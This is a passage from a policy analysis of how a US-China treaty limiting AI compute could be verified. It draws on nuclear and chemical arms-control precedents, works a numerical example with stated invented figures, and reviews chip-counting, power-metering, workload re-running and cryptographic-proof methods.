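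Iran's complaint is the one a Chinese planner would notice. Iran, a non-nuclear state, had let inspectors into its plants, and two nuclear-armed states later bombed those plants. Satellites and spies had identified the largest sites long before, so the attackers did not need the IAEA's records to find them. But Iran's experience shows that accepting safeguards on a site does not protect it from attack. A state that worries about handing over a list of its data centers could cite this without proving that the IAEA's records helped the attackers.

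Other complaints were about the privileges of the nuclear-weapon states. Geo News reported that negotiators had removed from the draft a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START. Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons blamed a "small handful of nuclear-armed states" and some of their allies for undermining the treaty while they expanded their arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) accepted that the war with Iran had held the conference back, but also blamed the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks about disarmament, and found them divided among themselves.

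Accounts differ somewhat on how much the failure reveals. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks that the conference, like those of 2015 and 2022, deadlocked over a single regional issue, and that such meetings should not focus on regional issues. On his account, the treaty's basic bargain may be in better shape than the failed documents suggest. But six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the bargain.

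The complaints in New York were mainly about the nuclear states' promise to disarm, rather than the number of inspectors in Japan or Germany. Non-nuclear states regard disarmament as what they were owed for accepting a lower status. If the leading state presented a fixed compute ratio as temporary, it would take on a similar obligation. Beijing would want a date for more equal quotas, and the history of the NPT would give it good reason to distrust a promise without one.

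Inspections have continued even when the treaty's conferences failed to agree, because a state's INFCIRC/153 agreement stays in force for as long as the state belongs to the treaty. Only North Korea has left, and the other members kept their obligations because each still had reasons to want its neighbors inspected. An agreement between only the United States and China, however, would end as soon as either of them left.

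## Trading inspection against quota size

A compute quota could be any number, so the United States and China could bargain over inspection and quota size together. China might accept more intrusive visits in return for more chips. Non-nuclear states cannot make this kind of trade under the NPT, because their limit is zero weapons however many inspectors they admit. American scientists and lawyers worked out much of the logic of such a trade in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union was the weaker and more secretive state.

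### The idea in the early 1960s

In 1960 Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who soon became President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that a treaty needs more inspection the fewer weapons it leaves, and drew the relationship as a curve. Hiding 20 missiles would add 2% to a permitted force of 1,000 but 40% to a force of 50. Rivals who could not agree on strict inspection could still disarm partway, keeping enough missiles that a few hidden ones would not matter.

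The Soviet Union did not want anyone counting the weapons each side kept. On September 20, 1961, John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, issued a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks. McCloy had wanted inspectors to confirm that the forces each side kept were within the agreed levels. Zorin would let inspectors watch weapons being destroyed but not check the rest, because he considered such checks "legalized espionage". The two men left McCloy's clause out of the statement and recorded their disagreement in letters.

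Under Zorin's position, inspectors could watch a state destroy 100 missiles but not find out whether it had 50 left or 500, which ruled out Wiesner's trade. Moscow had a good reason to refuse that month, because American intelligence was only just learning how few intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had, and a count would have confirmed it. China could take the same position on compute by letting inspectors watch it scrap old chips but not count the others. Washington would then learn almost nothing about whether China was within its quota.

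Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a compromise in which each country would divide its territory into zones and declare what it held in them. At each stage the other side would pick a zone, which would then open to inspectors. A country would have to declare every zone honestly because it could not know which would be picked next, but the other side would see only the zones it had picked. The United States included a version of this in the disarmament treaty it proposed in April 1962, but the Soviet Union did not accept it.

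Sohn's plan can deter cheating while most of a country stays closed. Suppose a state has ten zones and hides chips in two of them. If its rival opens two zones at random, it has a 38% chance of picking at least one with hidden chips, slightly above the 32% that deters cheating in Gan's model. But a careful cheater would put all its hidden chips in one zone, which cuts the chance to 20%. The rival would then need to open four zones to exceed 32%. Inspectors would also have to watch a zone's roads as soon as their government picked it, since trucks can move chips overnight.

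### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and it only illustrates how inspection and quota size interact. A has a quota of 100. Each state judges a deal by its worst-case ratio, which treats the rival's hidden margin (h) as real. B wants at least 0.45 times A's compute, and A wants at least 1.4 times B's. Inspection also has a transparency cost (c) for B, expressed as the number of quota points B would give up to avoid it. The smallest quota B will accept is

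0.45 × (100 + h) + c

and the largest quota A will concede to B is

100 / 1.4 − h.

| Inspection | Hidden margin on each side | Cost to B | Least B accepts | Most A concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 | 2 | 60.5 | 41.4 |
| Moderate | 15 | 4 | 55.75 | 56.4 |
| Intrusive | 5 | 20 | 67.25 | 66.4 |
| Intrusive, with better methods | 5 | 8 | 55.25 | 66.4 |

Under light inspection, B wants 0.45 × 130 + 2 = 60.5, but A offers only 71.4 − 30 = 41.4. Moderate inspection lowers B's demand to 55.75 and raises A's offer to 56.4, so a deal is possible. Intrusive inspection raises A's offer by another ten points, but B then wants 67.25 because the inspection harms it so much.

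Each point that inspection removes from the hidden margins raises A's offer by one point and lowers B's demand by 0.45, bringing them 1.45 points closer. Going from light to moderate inspection removes 15 points, which narrows the gap by 21.75, while the added harm to B is only 2 points. Going from moderate to intrusive inspection removes 10 points, which narrows the gap by 14.5, but the added harm to B is 16 points. Beyond some level, stricter inspection therefore makes a deal harder to reach, even though each side becomes more certain that the other is complying.

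If better methods cut B's cost of intrusive inspection from 20 to 8, B's minimum falls to 55.25, and both states would accept any quota from there to 66.4. Harack and colleagues think that research and government policy can reduce both the cost of verification and the security worries about it, so negotiators should not treat B's cost as fixed.

The range for a deal under moderate inspection is less than a point wide, so a small change can close it. The example assumes that inspection doesn't reduce the value of A's quota to A. If moderate inspection lowered that value by one point, to 99, A would offer B at most 99 / 1.4 − 15 = 55.71, just short of the 55.75 that B needs. An American negotiator whose companies objected even slightly to the inspections would have to turn the deal down.

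The same formulas give a version of Wiesner's curve for compute. If the margins and costs stay the same, a deal is possible only when A's quota is at least (1.45h + c) / 0.264.

| Inspection | Smallest quota for A that allows a deal |
|---|---|
| Light | 172 |
| Moderate | 97 |
| Intrusive, costing B 20 | 103 |
| Intrusive, costing B 8 | 58 |

In this example, the two states can set lower quotas by inspecting more only if B can tolerate the inspection, whereas Wiesner's argument implies that states always can. If B loses 20 points from intrusive visits, A's quota cannot go below 97 under any kind of inspection. If B loses 8, A's quota could fall to 58.

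### Counting tanks in Europe

In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It capped each alliance's tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks there, so the Soviet Union and its allies, which had many more, had to destroy most of theirs.

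The number of inspections a country had to accept grew with its forces. The treaty counted each country's "objects of verification", mainly military units and depots with weapons of the limited kinds. Inspectors could visit 20% of them in the first 120 days, 10% a year during the three years of reductions, 20% in a 120-day check after the reductions, and 15% a year after that. At the 15% rate, a country with 400 objects had to accept up to 60 visits a year, and a country with 100 had to accept up to 15.

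Inspecting the same percentage of sites in each country would answer a likely Chinese complaint that equal numbers of visits expose a larger share of sites in the country with fewer of them. With 100 American data centers and 20 Chinese ones, a 15% rate would give Chinese inspectors 15 visits and American inspectors three. A site with a false declaration would face the same chance of inspection in either country. Washington would probably still object, since the same number of extra chips changes the ratio of American to Chinese compute more when China has them.

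The Soviet Union tried to get around the CFE's caps in two ways. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It then claimed that several army units did not count because it had transferred them to coastal defense under the navy. The other members rejected this, and in June 1991 Moscow agreed to count the weapons in those units. A compute agreement would face similar maneuvers if it left out chips in other countries or allowed a government to exempt a data center by handing it to an intelligence agency.

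By 1995 the members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. But the treaty set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. Many of its members later joined NATO. Inspections worked reasonably well for years, but the balance negotiated in 1990 no longer suited Moscow, which suspended its participation in 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023. A quota ratio based on today's American lead in AI compute could become outdated much faster.

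### Iran's year of warning

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which China helped negotiate, based its limits on how much time other governments would have to respond if Iran broke it. American officials wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb if it openly broke the deal. Before the deal, it would have needed two or three months.

Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, does slightly less than one unit a year. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them, so producing a bomb's worth from natural uranium would have taken a little over a year. The deal also limited Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, so Iran could not start with most of the work already done.

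Iran accepted far more inspection than the NPT requires in exchange for keeping some enrichment, which Washington had long wanted to end completely. Inspectors could visit its enrichment plants every day, and could monitor its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25. If Iran objected to a visit elsewhere, a commission had to settle the dispute within 24 days.

The same method could apply to a compute quota. Suppose a dangerous training run would take a full year on 50 points of compute. A state with a quota of 50 that openly broke the agreement would need 12 months to complete the run. If it also had 15 points of hidden compute, it would need about nine.

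The warning time would shrink as software improved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a year later the 12-month run would take four months. To keep a year's warning, the two states would have to cut the quota by two thirds every year or restrict research. Iran's deal limited work on better centrifuges because it faced a slower version of the same problem.

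The deal did not last long enough to test most of this. The United States left in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in July 2019. In February 2021 it ended the extra access, including the monitoring of centrifuge workshops. The IAEA later said it could not reconstruct the missing records. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

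On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on June 22 the United States bombed the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

Iranian officials said that the inspections had helped the attackers. They accused the IAEA of giving Israel a pretext through its critical report and the board's vote, and of passing on information about nuclear sites and scientists. The agency denied this. Whether it gave Israel a pretext is partly a matter of judgment, since the vote came one day before the attack but Israel had clearly been planning for much longer. Iran has not proved that inspectors leaked information. It is more plausible that the agency's regular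 reports helped, because they usually reached the press within hours and described how many centrifuges each plant had and how much uranium Iran had enriched, which a military planner would have found useful.

Nobody bombed these plants between 2016 and 2018, when inspectors had the most access and Iran's stock of enriched uranium was smallest. The attacks came after Iran had cut that access and built up its stock. A Chinese planner might conclude that inspection is safe only while the rival keeps its side of the deal, and that the inspected state cannot take back what it has already revealed.

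In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law, and the agency's inspectors left the country. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the deal after United Nations sanctions returned later that month. Inspectors went back to some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power reactor, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. By early 2026 the IAEA could no longer confirm the size or location of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, and the war with Iran that year made a full return harder. The attackers also lost information, because inspectors had measured that stock regularly before June 2025.

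If Beijing feared the same outcome, it could ask for a promise that neither side would attack declared data centers. India and Pakistan made such a promise about nuclear facilities in 1988, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, through several military crises. Neither country inspects the other's sites, so the agreement is a precedent for telling a rival where sites are, but not for anything more intrusive.

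### Who bears the inspection in current AI proposals

The two most detailed proposals for AI rely on heavy inspection of both the United States and China. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would set the same limits for every member. Nobody could use more than 10^24 calculations to train a model, a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1, and runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and the two countries would each verify compliance independently.

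The treaty needs this much inspection because its limits are so low, as Wiesner's curve would predict. An H100 does about 10^15 calculations a second in the number format common in AI. At full efficiency, sixteen of them would need two years to reach the limit of 10^24 calculations, but a hidden site with 10,000 would reach it in little more than a day. Real training is less efficient, but the hidden site would still need only days.

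The draft is also a trade, though it is not presented as one. The United States would give up its lead, and China would give up its secrecy about chips and supply routes. The draft lists the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks, along with the risk that inspections would leak sensitive information. Both countries would keep their chips for running existing models. The draft considers the objection that this leaves a short breakout time, whereas destroying the chips and the factories might force a cheat to spend a decade rebuilding. It chooses to keep the benefits of current AI and rely on inspectors. The full treaty would be built up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

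The other proposal is Plan A, the centerpiece of *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor speaking only for himself, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers where each could send auditors. The forecasters estimate that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason they want the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

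The share of compute that a state could hide would therefore help determine how long an agreement could safely last. The 1.5% figure may be too low. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that about a million chips were untraceable, roughly 5% of the world total, although they did not assume that both governments would open their records. A secret project with three times as much compute would presumably need less than the decade assumed in Plan A.

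Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and the resulting models would be available to everyone, so the two would have equal status in capability whatever their chip counts. Astral Codex Ten reports the forecasters' view that China would accept because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the features that attract Beijing to the plan, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. In the worked example, if A insists on 1.4 times B's compute, it would reject a tie however good the inspections were.

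One of the plan's authors conceded part of this on a forum, writing that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal and the United States would have more, because the side falling behind generally wants a deal more. The minimums of 0.45 and 1.4 would therefore change during a long negotiation, and a quota ratio acceptable when talks began might not be by the time they finished.

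The AI Futures Project also relies on each country being able to destroy the other's compute, but only by losing its own. A critic pointed out that early-warning radars can detect incoming missiles, whereas a panel of experts would have to debate and decide whether an AI project had become dangerous. He also worried that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips might gain from destroying everyone's. Unequal quotas would make this worse, since with quotas of 100 and 50 the leading state would lose twice as much compute as its rival.

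The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of winning in its scenario and concludes that cheating would not be worth trying. A reader answered that slowing America down could be valuable to China in itself, so Beijing might sign and cheat even if it expected the covert project to fail. The objection is fair, but China would also have to slow its declared work, and discovery would end any benefit it got from the agreement.

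Plan A lets each country's stock of chips grow but restricts what the country does with them. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because governments could quickly redirect them to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. *additional research for plan a*, a list of open questions from the plan's authors, suggests a version that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms, on the expectation that it would be easier to enforce. That version would be close to a compute quota. Much of the inspection would shift from how American companies train models to how many chips each country has, which in practice would move much of the burden from the United States to China.

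### Writing the trade into a treaty

A treaty could count unverified compute toward its owner's quota. START similarly counted every Soviet SS-18 missile as carrying ten warheads, regardless of how many were on it. If inspectors could not account for 20,000 of the chips that factories had supplied to a state, it could use 20,000 fewer until it showed where the missing chips were.

In the worked example, A would concede at most 71.4 points to B, including anything B might be hiding. If the treaty set that total and let B choose the inspection level, B could declare 41.4 points under light inspection, 56.4 under moderate or 66.4 under intrusive. After subtracting the points it loses through transparency, B would be left with 39.4, 52.4 or 46.4, so it would choose moderate inspection. If better methods reduced the loss from intrusive inspection to 8, B would have 58.4 left and would choose that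 instead. A would not need to know how much inspection hurt B, because B would take that into account when choosing.

The rule makes a deal harder to reach if it applies to both states, as Beijing would surely demand. With 15 unverified points counted against its own quota of 100, A could declare only 85. It would then concede at most 45.7 to B, but B would want at least 49, so the deal would fail. The negotiators could fix this by raising A's total to 115, which would let it declare 100 again. Both governments would then have to explain at home why the published limits were higher than the amounts they expected either state to use.

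The same trade can also start with a low quota and raise it as a state allows more access. B would begin at 41.4 points and gain 15 when it accepted moderate inspection. The arithmetic is identical, but Chinese leaders might find it easier to accept a reward for openness than a penalty for secrecy. Washington would have to base the reward on how much the hidden margin shrank, not on the number of visits. Otherwise, China could earn the reward by opening a hundred data centers that satellites had already found while keeping its chip factories closed.

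On the pessimistic assumptions used earlier, uncertainty about Chinese production adds as much as 470,000 H100-equivalents a year to the hidden margin. If each point of margin removed justifies one point of quota, opening the factories to inspectors could justify up to that much extra quota for China each year. The same amount of American openness would lower China's demand by only 0.45 points for each point of margin. Openness therefore justifies more than twice as much quota when the weaker state provides it, which gives Beijing a valuable concession to offer.

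Finally, the two states could phase in both the limits and the inspections. The table uses the same invented ratios and costs, and assumes that better inspection methods are ready by the last stage.

| Stage | Inspection | A's quota | Range for B's quota | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | 180 | 96.5 to 98.6 | 1.85 to 1 |
| 2 | Moderate | 100 | 55.75 to 56.4 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | Intrusive, costing B 8 | 60 | 37.25 to 37.9 | 1.6 to 1 |

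B's share grows as it accepts more inspection, although both states end up with much less compute. Companies that had just bought chips would be hard to persuade to accept the reductions, but a state could make many of the cuts by not replacing old chips.

A phased treaty needs a rule for moving between stages. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the reverse case, gradually raising a cap on training compute as the danger recedes. He found that conditions that are easy to verify are often poor measures of whether AI has become safe, so he recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions. Moving between stages of inspection is simpler because the condition can be a fact about chips, such as whether inspectors have accounted for 95% of a year's factory output.

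Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a very large data center to date took about four months. The notice period should be at least as long as the slower builder needs to respond, and China probably needs more than four months.

Phasing is risky for the state that opens its sites first. China could not take back the results of a first count if Washington then refused to grant the quota it had promised for the next stage. Each quota increase should therefore take effect on the day the corresponding sites open. Sohn's zones would limit the loss further, since inspectors would not have seen the remaining zones if the process broke down halfway through.

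### Exaggeration and secrecy

If a state can gain quota by removing doubt, it might create doubt on purpose. China could hint at secret clusters that did not exist, then ask for more quota in return for letting inspectors confirm this. Under the rule in the example, it would gain nothing, because A's total of 71.4 stays fixed. Hinting at an extra 15 hidden points would lower B's starting quota by 15, and disproving them would only restore it. Bluffing would work if negotiators based the total on the stock each side claimed to have, or granted extra quota for each suspected chip that inspectors ruled out. They would have to fix the total before anyone made claims about secret chips.

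The rival has a stronger incentive to exaggerate how many chips are hidden. Every chip that Washington says China might be hiding would reduce what China could openly use, and American officials would face pressure to choose the highest estimate. It would have been absurd for a treaty to count against Moscow the 500 intercontinental missiles that American intelligence once expected it to have. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on a formula based on factory output and chips found, and to let the accused state challenge the result by opening the site in question.

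Counting unverified compute against a quota also penalizes a state that keeps secrets for reasons other than cheating. A state with nothing hidden could lose 15 points of real compute because it refused to let foreigners into certain buildings. That would be more than a quarter of B's 56 points but only 15% of A's 100. The rule does let the state decide whether keeping those buildings closed is worth the lost compute, which an absolute right of entry would not.

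Each side could keep a few closed military data centers, with inspectors staying outside and measuring only the power going in. The treaty would then deduct from the owner's quota as if each site were full of the best chips available. A 10 MW site would use up about 10,000 H100-equivalents even if half the racks were empty, and the deduction would rise each year as chips became more efficient. As long as China's own chips were less efficient, the deduction for such a site would exceed the computing power China actually had there. China could reduce the deduction by limiting the site's power supply, without letting inspectors in.

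## Inspection methods that reveal less

Measuring only the power that enters a closed military site is a crude way to check a limit without learning what the site does. Better methods would reduce the harm a state suffers by revealing information, which ruled out a deal under intrusive inspection in the worked example. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for inspections that limit what inspectors learn, and engineers are working on devices and mathematical proofs that could allow similar checks on AI chips.

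### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Any member of the convention can ask for a challenge inspection of a place in another member state that it suspects of breaking the rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends a team with nobody from either country on it. The inspected state has to let the team in, but it has a lot of control over what the team sees, under an arrangement called managed access. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the procedure:

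1. The accusing state names the site and explains its suspicion. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.
2. The accusing state draws a perimeter at least ten meters outside any building. If the inspected state objects, it has 24 hours to propose a wider one that contains the whole of the original. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the wider perimeter stands.
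3. Inspectors photograph and log the vehicles that leave, and may inspect them. They may not search people or private cars.
4. Within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, the team must get inside the perimeter that the accuser asked for. The host may cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers, and limit chemical tests to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors choose only a certain number of rooms or buildings.
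5. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is innocent, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

Inspecting rooms chosen at random keeps most rooms closed but still puts a cheating host at risk of being caught. Like Sohn's zones, this method works less well if the host moves everything forbidden into one room.

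Much of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedure would work in a data center. Managers could cover network equipment and customer labels, and inspectors could count chips in a random selection of halls. The time limits would not work as well. A delay of four and a half days matters less in a chemical inspection because chemicals leave traces in soil and on walls. Chips leave none, and a worker could carry several out in a private car, which the convention exempts from inspection. Removing thousands would leave rows of empty racks, but a small number could easily be removed unnoticed. A compute agreement would need faster entry or searches of people leaving, and either would be more intrusive.

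Nobody knows how well managed access would satisfy a suspicious rival, because no state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have asked for special missions instead, in Syria and elsewhere. The OPCW still trains inspectors for challenge inspections, but 51 members had not yet told it where a team should enter their country. One reason for the lack of requests may be that an accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose its spies. Washington and Beijing would have the same reason to hesitate before requesting an inspection of a suspected data center. A fixed number of visits each year would avoid this problem, because they would not require an accusation.

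### Counting and sealing chips

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

Seals would reduce the number of visits. After a count, inspectors could close each server with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and later check the seals instead of counting again. However, technicians would have to break the seals to repair servers. A site with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers if each holds eight, and if 5% of them needed repairs each year (an invented figure), technicians would break about 12 seals a week. Either an inspector would have to live nearby or cameras would have to record every repair. Baker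 and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that still has to be designed and manufactured.

Inspectors could also protect a state's supply routes by attaching their own numbered tags to chips and leaving the makers' serial numbers covered. The tags would let them avoid counting a chip twice without learning who first bought it. However, they could not match chips to factory records, so they would find it harder to work out how many were missing. Brazil's covered centrifuges created the same difficulty.

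### Reports without an address

A chip could report its rough location over the internet. It would answer messages from servers in known places, signing each answer with a secret key stored inside it, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within ten milliseconds of the server's message is at most 1,000 kilometers away. This could show that a chip was still in China without giving a military planner a target. But using several servers could narrow the area, so the two states would have to agree on how many to use. Scher and Thiergart warn that if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

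Reports from chips do not prove that a state has no others, since the state could leave the extra ones disconnected. The reports would therefore help only alongside factory counts, or if chips stopped working when they failed to report.

Harack and colleagues suggest researching another way to hide data centers' locations. Inspectors would examine a data center built inside shipping containers, and the state would then move it to an undisclosed place under continued monitoring. This would suit armed forces that worry about attack, but the monitoring equipment would have to send its readings without revealing its location.

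Sealed power meters could also report how much power a site uses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists them as an option for existing hardware and notes that they cannot show what the chips compute. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a conservative upper bound on the hidden computing that a given power reading would allow. This bound would not reveal chips that were switched off.

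Meters can also reveal sensitive information. The same paper cites research in which observers worked out a model's design from the magnetic field around a chip. Hourly averages would reveal much less than thousands of readings a second, so the states would have to agree on how often a meter could report.

### Re-running a sample of the work

If an agreement limited the size of training runs as well as the number of chips, inspectors would need to know whether a company had described its work truthfully. They could check this with hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Any change to the data produces a different code, and nobody can work backward from the code to the data.

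1. A device on a data center's outside connections calculates a hash of everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. The operator keeps the data.
2. The inspecting state picks some hashes at random.
3. The operator sends the matching data, and the model that produced it, to a sealed facility that both states guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, run the work again, and report only whether the results agree.

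*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device for the first step. The device uses a passive splitter to copy the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the operator can see exactly what the inspecting state receives. If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however many records there were in total. If it misreported 0.01%, the same calculation gives a 27% chance.

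Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It would stop an operator from sending out the results of secret work through the monitored cables, but would not detect the work itself or a disk carried out of the building. Exact repetition is also hard because the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time.

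The sealed facility is the hardest part politically. It would protect model weights from inspectors, but the best models of both countries would pass through one building. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and no such facility exists. An American company would have to believe that Chinese guards and engineers had found no way to copy its model, and a Chinese company would have the same worry about the Americans.

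Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace* describes two small projects that were testing parts of this in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. Amodo has an interest in the field's success, and a rack is tiny compared with a site of 100,000 chips.

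A separate sensor could check that nothing else was running. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor, which never read any data, to the power supply of an H200 hosted by Amodo. Kimpson first recorded the current during permitted work, then had software flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If every chip at a 100,000-chip site had a sensor with that error rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on an honest first recording. Kimpson tested one chip and a small model, and did not test the method against an operator who adapted to it.

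For a limit on cluster size, Scher and Thiergart prefer a simpler check. Inspectors would restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to send text to users but too little for the groups to train a model together efficiently. The inspectors would need physical access to the cables but no access to the code. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing technology would be enough.

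### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could prove that it had run a particular computation on a particular model and keep the model secret, without a sealed facility or an inspector. Checking such a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it takes far longer than the computation itself.

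Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model with further training) took two to four minutes on one data-center chip for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about a thousand times longer than the step itself. At that rate, proving 0.1% of a training run would use as much computing as the whole run. The overhead would probably be higher for full training, since the fine-tuning changed only a small part of each model.

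*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this heavy computation by proving the finished model's test results instead. The developer first commits to the model's weights, much as an operator commits to its data with hashes. An auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model did on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The weights stay hidden, but the auditor has to know the model's general design. This method could help governments test dangerous models, but it would not help with a quota, because a model's score does not show how much compute went into training it.

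### Who gains from hiding workloads

| Method | Secrets it can protect | What the rival still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing | Models, data and customers; suppliers, if tags replace serial numbers | Addresses and the number of chips |
| Remote reports | Exact addresses and workloads | Rough locations and the number of chips that report |
| Re-running samples | Models and data, if the sealed facility is secure | Addresses and roughly how much work each site does |
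| Cryptographic proofs | Models and data | Whatever the proof states |

The more elaborate inspection methods mostly protect models and training techniques, which are mainly American secrets. In the earlier invented figures, inspecting both chip supply and training records caused harm of 28 to the United States and 18 to China. If new tools removed 90% of the harm from checking training records but only a quarter of the harm from counting chips and tracing their supply, the totals would fall to 5.4 for the United States and 12.2 for China. Both states would be better off, but the harm to China would be more than twice the harm to the United States. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a larger quota.

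Hiding addresses and suppliers would help China more than the United States, because China has fewer sites and more to fear from American export officials. These protections are less developed than simple counting, and covering the serial numbers makes the count less reliable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that transparency and security conflict most when basic information, such as the location or amount of compute, could reveal other secrets.

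### Proving that a total is below a ceiling

A quota limits a state's total compute, so inspectors must learn something about that total to check it. But they do not need the exact number, because the worst-case ratio does not depend on the weaker state's actual stock. If China had a quota of 50, Washington would plan for 50 plus the hidden margin whether China held 30 or 49.

A state can already use cryptography to prove that a secret number is below a limit. It would publish a commitment to the number of chips at each site, which fixes the number without revealing it. Anyone can add certain kinds of commitment to get a commitment to the total, and the state can then prove that this total is no more than its quota. The proof takes little computation because it involves a few numbers rather than the billions in an AI model. Some digital currencies use the same technique to hide the size of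 payments.

The proof shows only that the committed numbers add up to less than the quota. Inspectors still have to check that those numbers match the real chips, and they learn a site's number when they count its chips. If China had 30 sites and inspectors found an average of 100,000 chips at three chosen at random, they would estimate a total of about 3 million. Sampling therefore protects the details of the other 27 sites much better than it protects the total.

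Inspections would reveal less if they counted capacity instead of chips. With a quota of 3 million H100-equivalents, China could have up to 300 halls, each with too little power and cooling to run more than 10,000. Inspectors would check the power supply and the number of halls but not the racks, so China could hold only 1.8 million without anyone confirming it. This extends the rule for closed military sites to the whole country, including the yearly adjustment for more efficient chips. China would waste money on empty halls, and satellites might detect heat from the halls in use.

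The search for undeclared chips is a harder problem because inspectors have to account for every chip that factories supplied to show that none are missing, and doing so reveals the total. In principle, the state could commit to each figure cryptographically and prove that the number supplied matched the number accounted for without disclosing either. This would require sealed counters at the factory gates that both governments trusted. Washington would still have its own estimate of how many foreign-made chips China had, so the method would mainly hide China's domestic production.

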